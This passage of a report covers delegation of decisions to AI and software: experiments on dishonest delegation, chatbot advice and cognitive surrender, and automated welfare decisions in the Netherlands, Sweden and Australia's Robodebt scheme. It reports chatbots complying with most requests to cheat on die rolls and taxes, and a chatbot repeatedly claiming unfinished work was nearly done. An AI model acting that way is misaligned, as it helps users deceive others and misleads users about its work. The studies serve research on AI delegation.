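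This explanation does not fully account for the results with explicit rules. People who used these rules had to spell out any lie, yet a quarter of them cheated, compared with one in twenty of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps cheating is easier when something else enters the number.

The 15% figure probably overstates how many people meant to lie. The researchers counted participants as honest only if they set the dial all the way to accuracy, so anyone who stopped one step short counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers compared the totals people reported instead, and when they relabeled the ends of the dial.

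Managers often give software a goal and leave the method open. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software that its seller advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". A landlord could use it without proposing a cartel to anyone, but it was later involved in a price-fixing case.

### Agents who refuse

Chatbots accept instructions in ordinary language, so the researchers could directly compare them with human agents. They asked 390 people to write one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted.

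About a quarter of the instructions were requests to cheat, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. People did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from a person. In a second game, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax on the declared amount, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 83% of their income and the human agent 85%. The vagueness of the instruction therefore affected what people asked for much more than the type of agent did.

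The type of agent did matter when people asked for cheating. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents complied with instructions to cheat as much as possible 42% of the time in the die-roll task, while the chatbot GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax game, the rates were 26% and 61%. The difference remained when Köbis and colleagues gave human agents the instructions written for chatbots and gave chatbots the instructions written for humans.

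Replacing human agents with GPT-4 would therefore more than double the amount of full cheating on the die rolls, even if nobody asked for more cheating. About half of the human agents used their power to refuse, giving up a very small bonus to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that power.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 refuse requests to cheat on the die rolls. With no warning added, Llama complied with 79% of requests for full cheating and the other three models with 98%. To discourage cheating, the researchers added one of three warnings, either to the background instructions that a company writes for its chatbot or to the end of the user's request. One warning said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third flatly forbade misreporting.

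The flat prohibition at the end of the request worked best. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating regardless of the message's wording or position, but the three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the request ended with that prohibition. A company could add it to every request automatically, but it would have to foresee what its customers might lie about, since a ban on misreporting die rolls does not prevent cheating on taxes. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and finding out how current ones behave would require repeating the test.

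### Hiring someone to be selfish

People used other people in this way before they had AI. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber gave participants money that they could share with a stranger. Some participants decided how much to give in each round themselves, while others hired an agent to decide for them. The strangers received much less when agents decided, often close to nothing, because participants tended to hire the agents who gave the least and so didn't have to tell any agent to be mean.

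These results make the human refusals in the die-roll task less reassuring. Köbis and colleagues assigned agents to instructions, so an agent who refused lost a few cents but kept her position. Hamman's agents had to be hired, and generous ones lost business. Where managers pick their own staff, people who would refuse may not keep their jobs for long. Köbis and colleagues also had participants choose agents after seeing how the agents had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

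In all these experiments, people found it morally easier to act selfishly when they delegated, whether to a person or a program. Delegating can also reduce the risk of blame, as when a judge follows a risk score's recommendation. But delegation does not always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a game in which a group risks losing its money unless its members together pay enough into a common fund. Groups did better when members delegated their play to programs. This is probably because people had to commit in advance and could not stop paying halfway through out of anger at someone who paid less.

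### The price of keeping a decision

In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, the instruction writers tried the task themselves and delegated it to both kinds of agent. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. They paid nothing to state this preference, but economists have also measured how much people will pay to keep a decision.

In *The Control Premium*, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. They separately asked participants how likely each answer was to be right, to avoid mistaking overconfidence for a love of control. Based on those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15%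 of her expected earnings. For example, a participant who gives her partner a 60% chance of being right and herself 55% gives up about 8% by betting on herself.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, 2014) measured the same thing without relying on stated beliefs. A participant could run a project herself or leave it to a partner. She named the least effort she would require from her partner before handing over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it away should have been equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds, so the researchers later offered her the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked what sure payment each was worth to her. If she had cared only about money, she would have named the same sum twice. On average, participants valued the gamble that came from delegating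 about 17% more, which was the extra they had required to give up control.

So a loan officer would probably accept somewhat worse results to keep making the decisions, and a bank that plans to automate her job should expect her to object even if the software is better. But a preference worth 8% to 17% would do little to protect her job if the software costs a tenth of her salary. In both experiments the person who enjoyed control also paid for it, whereas when an employee keeps a decision, her employer pays, and an employer under pressure from competitors may not want to. The alternative in both experiments was also to let another person decide, and people may value control differently when the alternative is software.

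### Small adjustments

People also seem to be satisfied with little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked participants to forecast school students' scores on a standardised test. Participants earned more for being accurate, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Fewer than half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about seven in ten did when they could change each forecast slightly. It made hardly any difference whether they could move a forecast by two, five or ten points on a 100-point scale.

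They also forecast better, because more of them used the model. This finding is easy to apply, and it is useful to anyone who wants people to accept software, whether the software is good or bad. A person who can move a forecast by two points has almost no effective control over it, but she is about as willing to rely on the model as someone who can move it by ten. A bank could let its loan officer adjust each score by 2% and hear few complaints from her, while the software went on making the decisions. Tests of human overseers examine whether someone in her position would catch the software's mistakes.

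### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a working paper from the University of Pennsylvania, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do with a chatbot's answer when they are free to reject it. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

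Participants who had access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site, people without the chatbot got about 46% right. Those who had it scored 71% when it was right and roughly 31% when it was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, they followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. People who used the chatbot were also 11.7% more confident in their answers, according to Gizmodo, even though some of the advice was wrong.

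Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem you are solving yourself. Surrender persisted under time pressure. It also persisted when people were paid for each correct answer and told whether they had been right, although this improved their scores. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed hard thinking less, surrendered more often.

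Kyle Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that participants accepted a chatbot's faulty answers 73.2% of the time across all three experiments and overruled them 19.7% of the time. These figures make the damage look larger than it was, because people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong anyway. A better measure is the drop in correct answers, from 46% without a chatbot to 31% when the chatbot was wrong.

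It is also not obvious that the participants were foolish to rely on the chatbot. If it is right on a share *q* of the questions, and people go on following it as they did in the first experiment, their average score will be

71*q* + 31(1 − *q*) = 31 + 40*q*,

which is higher than 46 whenever *q* is above 0.375. A chatbot that is wrong on six questions in ten would still leave them slightly better off. The trouble is that they could not tell which answers were wrong. A bank that keeps an officer to check its software needs her for exactly those cases, and an officer who behaved like these participants would miss about four in five of them.

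### Asking a chatbot what to do

Unlike quiz questions, decisions about a marriage or a career may have no single right answer, and people care more about whether the decision is their own. The best evidence on these decisions comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. A Claude model rated the conversations on a scale from "none" to "severe", so that no researcher had to read private messages.

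Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. The action category is the closest to delegation as this report uses the word, and its severe cases involved people who handed over many decisions in several parts of their lives. Moderate cases, in which somebody regularly left significant but isolated decisions to Claude, were much more common, at about one in 113. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

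Claude did not pressure people in most of these conversations. They asked what they should do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Some asked for a complete message to a partner or relative, sent it unchanged, and came back to say that it had not sounded like them and that they regretted it. Signs that someone had acted in a way they regretted appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not come back to say so.

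Users gave a larger share of positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. Ratings fell below average where people appeared to have acted on the advice and regretted it, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. Companies use ratings to train chatbots, and a company that trained only on them could produce a chatbot that takes over more of its users' decisions. The researchers tested a model of the kind that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. It neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers, so the danger is less acute than the raw ratings suggest.

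In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. The method for grading potential is also fairly rough. In validation, more than 95% of its grades came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could not tell what happened to the people afterwards.

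### People who feel more capable

For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025, using video diaries and two-hour interviews. Participants most often reported that AI had given them more control over their lives. A woman in Singapore credited it with her higher pay and with the respect male colleagues now showed her. A father felt better able to judge the specialists treating his autistic son.

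Errors rarely put them off. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, she found she would have to make it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with larger matters, including leaving a religious cult.

The interviews and the study of Claude could be describing the same conversations, though they seem to contradict each other. One interviewee, a woman with several jobs and little support from friends or family, relied on a chatbot as her adviser and "big sister". She credited it with helping her to leave her partner, and felt stronger for it. If she had been using Claude, Anthropic's method might well have flagged the conversation as one in which a chatbot told somebody how to judge her relationship. Which description is right depends on whether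 she left for her own reasons, and neither study can establish that.

There are also reasons to discount these positive findings. Google's research group Jigsaw paid for the study, and Google sells a chatbot. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used AI every day, which leaves out anyone who tried it and gave up. They measured how capable people felt, not what they could do, and they acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. Several participants suspected this too, including one who worried that he was "getting dumb" when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum.

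Even these enthusiasts generally did not feel that AI gave them more influence over the labour market, the government or technology itself. This fits the argument about gradual disempowerment, but 51 interviews cannot show that AI made people feel powerless, and many people felt powerless over government before they used chatbots.

### From a laboratory to an office

Because people were randomly assigned to use a dial or write rules, we can be confident that the dial itself increased cheating. No study of a real company could isolate the cause so cleanly, because managers who prefer vague targets may also be less scrupulous.

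We cannot learn from an experiment of this kind how large the effect would be in an institution. A manager who inflates a figure may gain a bonus of thousands but risk her job, and it is hard to guess which would matter more to her. Her colleagues may also encourage her or report her, whereas Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks had no social side. They also point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a word to a subordinate, which should make some managers careful. A large employer could measure the effect by randomly giving some managers a dial and others a set of rules, then auditing the results.

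The experiments' short duration is a more serious limitation. A participant who follows a chatbot's advice for half an hour still has her own skills and can ignore it on the next question, but an official who has followed software for ten years may no longer be able to decide without it.

In these experiments, the decisions belonged to the participants, and their own earnings depended on them. Many participants could also choose whether to delegate at all. In a government office or a bank, a minister or a board usually makes that choice, and seldom consults the officials and loan officers who would pay 15% to keep deciding.

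## Dutch and Swedish benefit offices: from caseworkers to software

Decisions about Dutch student grants passed from officials to software over about thirty years. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) divides the change into three stages: officials decide, officials work through a computer, and the computer decides. It starts with the "street-level bureaucrat", the American political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with citizens and has considerable discretion over what each of them gets.

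### From the street to the screen

Until the mid-1960s, officials at the education ministry's State Student Grants Department decided for themselves whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, which the ministry saw as more of a favour than a right. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, phoned students to ask how they were doing, and asked deans about their progress. Most officials knew their applicants, because largely the same students applied every year. They also gave some girls less than boys, on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

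A superior had to sign these decisions, but a student who felt wronged had little recourse outside the ministry. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) write in *Automated Discretion* that the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative disputes until after the 1980s.

The department's first computers only stored records and printed letters. But to automate one step of a decision, an office has to standardise the steps before it. A printed letter needs a fixed list of possible outcomes. To sort students into those outcomes, officials need a standard method of assessment, which requires a form that collects the same facts about every student. Growing numbers of applicants also pushed the department to standardise. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal.

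A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and a new agency replaced the department. Its staff spent their days typing students' forms into a computer, which made the decision and printed it. A student who wanted a person to consider her case had to lodge a formal objection, which went to an appeals department where the agency had kept a few officials of the old kind.

### From the screen to the system

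By the mid-1990s, many students were complaining and staff were bored with work that had become a conveyor belt. The agency reorganised again around 1996. Students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency's computers collected income data from the tax authority and personal details from municipalities. The remaining staff built and maintained the systems, managed the process, answered questions or handled objections.

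By then a student could take her objection to an administrative court without hiring a lawyer. As students' right to challenge a refusal grew stronger over the decades, it also became unlikely that any official had read their applications.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion had moved to the people who turn law into code, because a computer needs exact definitions of terms that legislators leave vague. Suppose the rules let the agency ignore the income of parents who refuse to support their child. An official could read the family's letters and judge whether the refusal was genuine. A designer has to choose a test the computer can apply, such as whether parent and child have had separate addresses for two years, and that test then decides every such case. In the real system, designers had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected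 their interpretation.

Nobody elects these designers, and applicants never meet them. Ministers and senior managers still have formal control, because they must approve each new application or link between systems, but they often lack the expertise to check what they are approving. Bovens and Zouridis found that politicians had agreed to the rule changes and the computer spending without openly debating whether they wanted the transformation that resulted. This resembles the series of small steps that Kulveit and colleagues describe. However, control over student grants went to other people, and although applicants had more trouble finding them, parliament could still have called them to account.

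Zouridis and colleagues cite a Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), which found that staff in automated offices still had discretion in interpreting cases, but their managers could no longer see them using it. An official who enters the data can influence the result by choosing how to describe the applicant, but loses that influence when applicants fill in the forms themselves.

### Fairer and less forgiving

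The software treated girls and boys alike and could not take into account who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research showing that decisions followed the law more closely when software supported officials throughout. Most of the errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the middle stage, in which officials work through a screen, may therefore be the worst of the three. If so, adding a person at the end may not be enough to make automated decisions safe.

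Their second case is traffic fines. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver proved convincingly that a road sign had been missing. After cameras and fixed penalties were introduced, the law no longer allowed this. At first, the new collection agency did not even print its telephone number on the fines. Bovens and Zouridis argue that a rule applied without regard to circumstances can be as arbitrary as a moody official.

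They propose hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rules when the result is plainly unjust. They also want parliament to review how agencies translate laws into software, and agencies to publish their decision rules online. Their account covers large offices that handle thousands of similar cases under "if this, then that" rules. They leave open whether teaching, nursing and policing will change in the same way.

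### Chains of computers

Zouridis and colleagues revised this account in 2020, after van Eck had studied Dutch child benefit and income tax. Software now worked in chains across several agencies. When parents register a birth, the municipality's computer notifies the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares a child benefit application and asks the parents to check it. In 2014 the bank's computer made 77% of the decisions on these applications. The bank's computer then notifies another agency, whose computer starts preparing an application for an income-related supplement. The tax authority's computers decided about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and other agencies used the assessed incomes in their own decisions.

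An error can therefore spread to agencies that did not make it, and it is hard to undo. In the systems that van Eck studied, staff sometimes could not delete a code that recorded a withdrawn decision, and could only attach a note that it was wrong. Even the agencies' own IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the old software. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis had proposed publishing these rules, but someone would first have to reconstruct them.

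The revision also adds software developers and data analysts to the people with discretion. Developers had gained more freedom because agencies had moved from huge IT projects to small improvements that the developers proposed. Data analysts had begun to look for patterns that might indicate fraud, and so to influence whom officials investigated. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) had already argued in a Dutch law journal that controls by superiors, judges and politicians were no longer enough.

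The student finance agency's successor, DUO, later proved them right about the analysts. From 2012 it used a risk score to choose which students to check for falsely claiming the larger grant for those living away from home, though officials visited the homes and made the final accusations themselves. Students scored higher if they were young, in vocational education or registered close to their parents, and the agency ended up investigating students with a migration background far more often than others. The Dutch government had already fallen in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In 2024 the government apologised for DUO's checks and promised to repay about €61 million to more than 10,000 students.

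### Trelleborg and Kungsbacka

In Sweden, municipalities pay social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people who cannot support themselves. Trelleborg, a town on the south coast, began automating these decisions around 2017. Software compares an application with data from other authorities, calculates the payment and can approve it, often within a day. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, reports that the number of caseworkers handling applications fell from 11 to 3. The municipality wanted staff to spend more time helping people find work.

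When Kungsbacka, a municipality near Gothenburg, set out to copy the Trelleborg model, 12 of its 16 caseworkers reportedly resigned. Swedish social workers often worried that automation would stop them from noticing other problems. Tax records don't show whether someone who comes in about the rent is also drinking heavily or living with a violent partner.

By resigning, the caseworkers in Kungsbacka gave up more over a decision than participants in the control experiments did, although Sweden was short of social workers and they could expect to find other jobs. But resigning is a risky way to defend human judgment, because it leaves the employer with fewer people who can decide without the software and a stronger reason to buy it.

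When a journalist asked for Trelleborg's code, the municipality refused. He appealed, and in 2020 a court ruled that Sweden's law on public access to official documents covered the code. This access is close to what Bovens and Zouridis had asked for, though few applicants could read the code without help.

### What the Swedish auditors found

State agencies automate on a much larger scale. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) reports that 13 agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, and that software made 121 million of them on its own. The agencies' systems, the first of which dated from the 1970s, followed coded rules and did not use AI to make decisions.

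The full Swedish version, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), examines three kinds of decision in detail.

| Decision | Number in 2019 | Share made by software alone | Fall in cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | 27% since 2014 |
| Personal income tax | 6.7 million | about 90% | 35% since 2015 |
| Learner's permits for drivers | 353,000 | 56% | 31% since 2011 |

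The auditors could attribute the savings to automation only for parental benefit, which the Social Insurance Agency automated in 2014. By 2019 the agency had 19% fewer caseworkers for this benefit while making more decisions. The share of parents who received an answer within 30 days rose from 88% to 94% in the first year. At the Tax Agency, part of the apparent saving came from bookkeeping changes and from moving staff to company taxes.

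Ten of the 13 agencies also said they now treated people more equally. Nobody at the three agencies had measured this, but it is plausible, since every application goes through the same automatic checks. The software can approve parental benefit, but only a caseworker can refuse it, whether in full or in part. Dutch students did not have this safeguard after 1986.

The weaknesses were in how the agencies looked for mistakes. In a 2016 pilot study, the Social Insurance Agency checked 1,000 random parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days paid. Some parents had claimed benefit for days when they were working. Four years later the agency still had no permanent random or risk-based checks on this benefit. A Swedish government delegation had warned in *Digitalisering och AI för korrekta utbetalningar* (2019) that automation can make checks more uniform but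 can also lead agencies to drop important ones.

The agency did not allow its caseworkers to make up for the missing checks. If a caseworker suspected an error that the system had not flagged, she was supposed to leave it alone and trust the system to stop the case later, even if it was a common error for which the system had no check. The rule had a respectable purpose, equal treatment, but it also meant that caseworkers had to ignore some mistakes they recognised. Some distrusted the system enough to repeat its work anyway.

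At the Tax Agency, by contrast, staff sometimes skipped checks that the system had assigned to them, and the agency's own analysts questioned whether its controls were credible. The Transport Agency, which issues learner's permits, stopped sampling fully automated decisions in 2018 because it had never found an error in its samples. None of the three agencies had found a programming error in the decisions that the auditors examined, but Riksrevisionen concluded that the agencies were not checking enough to detect wrong decisions reliably. Across all 13 agencies, members of the public and caseworkers discovered errors almost as often as the agencies' own follow-up did.

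The auditors recommended that the Social Insurance Agency continue its work on risk-based checks for parental benefit. The agency already used them for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the risk score behind those checks had disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. More checking can therefore bring back the unequal treatment that automation was supposed to remove, unless an agency also selects some cases at random.

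### Could officials take the decisions back?

The audit's figures allow a rough estimate of what it would take to return Swedish parental benefit decisions to caseworkers. At the 2014 ratio of caseworkers to decisions, the Social Insurance Agency would need over 50% more caseworkers than it had in 2019 to handle 3.3 million decisions. At the 2014 cost of 269 kronor per decision, instead of 197, it would spend about 240 million kronor more a year. Both estimates are too low, because software already made 28% of the decisions in 2014. Still, a rich country could afford this, and the caseworkers who handle the difficult cases could train new colleagues.

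The Transport Agency could not quickly switch to processing all its applications by hand. It told the auditors that it did not have enough caseworkers. It had found this out in 2019, when its system slowed down and passed more cases than usual to staff. Long queues formed even though the software was still working. With about 70 full-time staff and some 200,000 automated decisions a year, the agency would probably need several months to recruit and train enough people, and applicants would have to wait.

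The Netherlands would find it harder to return decisions to caseworkers. Legislators have adapted laws and definitions to suit the computers, and a delay at one agency can hold up the next. Before officials could take over child benefit, someone would have to work out which rules the software had actually been applying. Few students would want the old grants department back, with its officials' opinions on sewing and cars. Bovens and Zouridis themselves accept that officials in a large welfare state can no longer account for every decision.

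Returning a small share of the decisions to caseworkers would be more realistic. If Swedish caseworkers decided a random one in fifty parental benefit applications from scratch, they would handle 66,000 a year. At the 2014 cost, this would come to about 18 million kronor, less than 3% of what the agency spends on administering the benefit. The caseworkers would stay in practice, and the agency could investigate any differences between their decisions and the software's as possible errors.

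## Robodebt: an Australian debt scheme that was automated and then withdrawn

Australia automated a harsher decision than Sweden, where software could approve parental benefit but only a caseworker could refuse it. Under the scheme Australians called Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used software from July 2015 to November 2019 to work out that people had been overpaid benefits and to demand the money back. The scheme had no proper basis in law, and the government eventually stopped it, cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

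### Who had to prove the debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their income every two weeks, but employers at the time gave the tax office a single figure that could cover a whole year. The department had compared the two sets of records for years. According to the overview of a Royal Commission's final report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more exact payment details. The department might claim a debt only after these steps.

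Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure counted as correct unless the person receiving benefits disproved it. She received a letter telling her to explain the mismatch online. If she didn't reply or had no records, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated her benefit for each fortnight, treated the difference as a debt and could add a 10% penalty. Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that it matched her real income.

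The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business. The department also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website instead of talking to staff.

### One year, averaged

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 in that fortnight. She truthfully reports no income and receives 13 × A$500 = A$6,500.

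Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. On that income, her benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | A$500 |
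| Benefit due on actual income | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

The software therefore calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, for someone who owes nothing. An officer following the old procedure would have asked when the job ended and closed the file. The software would also have reached the right result if the employer had given the job's exact dates, but employers only had to name the financial year.

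Even an honest reply could produce the debt. The letter asked people to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned. Both were correct in this woman's case, and she had no warning that the software would then spread the money over the whole year.

Averaging can also understate a debt. Someone who earned A$2,000 in a fortnight and claimed the full A$500 benefit by hiding that income owes all A$500, but if the averaged income is A$1,000, the software would find a debt of only A$450. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, averaging gave wrong results in 95% of cases in pilot testing, and most of the errors overstated the debt. The method works only for steady incomes, but many people who need benefits have casual or seasonal work.

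### Savings first, law later

The scheme began as a way to save money. The government elected in 2013 had promised to reduce public debt. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, told an interviewer that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials in the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme to ministers in February 2015. By May it was the main part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the expected savings depended on keeping officers out of the process.

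The estimate was doubtful from the start. The department had found 866,857 mismatches from three past years and assumed they amounted to a large sum in unpaid debts. But a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already checked the most suspicious files from those years. The Commission thought these checks had probably recovered most of the money.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful because the law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The February proposal to Morrison said that the law would have to change. By early March, the version prepared for cabinet said that no new law was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission did not believe that anyone closely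 involved could have thought the legal problem had gone away. A new law would have had to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them, and parliament might well have refused to pass it.

The Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. He rejected its findings against him. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes passages in which the Commission described how his public language and the search for savings put pressure on officials. According to a government summary of the report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released, the Commissioner found it remarkable how far public servants had been prepared to go to oblige ministers.

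This is evidence of pressure, but not of a reward for delivering the scheme. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services until 2017, later ran the social services department and then foreign affairs, but it would be hard to show that she got either post because of Robodebt. Officials had a simpler incentive. Their minister wanted savings, and insisting on a new law would have risked most of the expected A$1.7 billion.

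### Twenty thousand letters a week

In the last stage of a limited release in 2016, the online system handled about 1,000 people. That September the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. At the old pace, reviewing the 866,857 mismatches would have taken them 43 years.

The department had reason to expect many averaged debts. In pilots the year before, only about 40% of people had made contact, and many of the others had moved house or no longer checked their government account. Under the new system, failing to respond led to an averaged debt. By late January 2017, the department had claimed averaged debts from 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The software also had ordinary faults, sometimes deleting income that people had declared or counting a job twice because it failed to match two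 versions of an employer's name.

Beach recounts that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people over the whole scheme and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On average, it claimed roughly A$4,070 per person and recovered roughly A$1,970 from each person who paid. The department deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and hired private debt collectors. Some people first learned of their alleged debts from these collectors.

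In its 2021 judgment on a first compensation settlement, the Federal Court of Australia recorded that people had told it the scheme caused them financial hardship, severe anxiety and the shame of being treated as cheats. Some said they had considered suicide, and one mother said that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money he did not owe. The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence to the Royal Commission, which also knew of a third death that appeared to result from one of the scheme's letters.

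Robodebt also lost money. The Commission estimated that the scheme cost about A$971 million to run and wind back, and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out the estimate at the press conference on the report's release, recorded in Bill Shorten's *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

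### Five years to stop it

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. By the end of May 2017, its members had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The department recalculated those debts as the tribunal directed but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, so no court had the chance to settle the question for all recipients. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

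Newspapers had carried many reports of wrong debts since December 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, looked into the scheme. In April 2017 he reported technical problems but accepted the debts as accurate on the available information. Ministers cited his report against critics from then on. The Royal Commission later found that the Department of Social Services had helped to deceive his office. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, told the department in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, but officials never asked for a final version.

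The government gave way only after two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took their debts to the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on income averaging. But at the suggestion of government lawyers, it also consulted the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He concluded in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November a minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaged income alone, and eight days later the government accepted a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

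The government withdrew the scheme nearly five years after the first legal warning and three years after the press reports began. The tribunal had seen the mistake early but could only correct one debt at a time, and the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. The two women's Federal Court cases led to the withdrawal because the government expected to lose, and a ruling would have applied to far more people than the two of them.

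### Paying people back

Lawyers started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. The government promised in May 2020 to refund everything it had collected through averaging, after the Solicitor-General advised that it could not defend part of the case. A settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. The judge saw little evidence at that stage that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive mistake was more likely than a conspiracy.

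The Labor Party had promised an inquiry, and after winning the 2022 election it set up the Royal Commission, which could compel people to testify and hand over documents. The Commission made thousands of documents public, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action then tried to reopen the settlement, claiming misfeasance in public office, which means that officials harmed people while knowing they were acting unlawfully or not caring whether they were.

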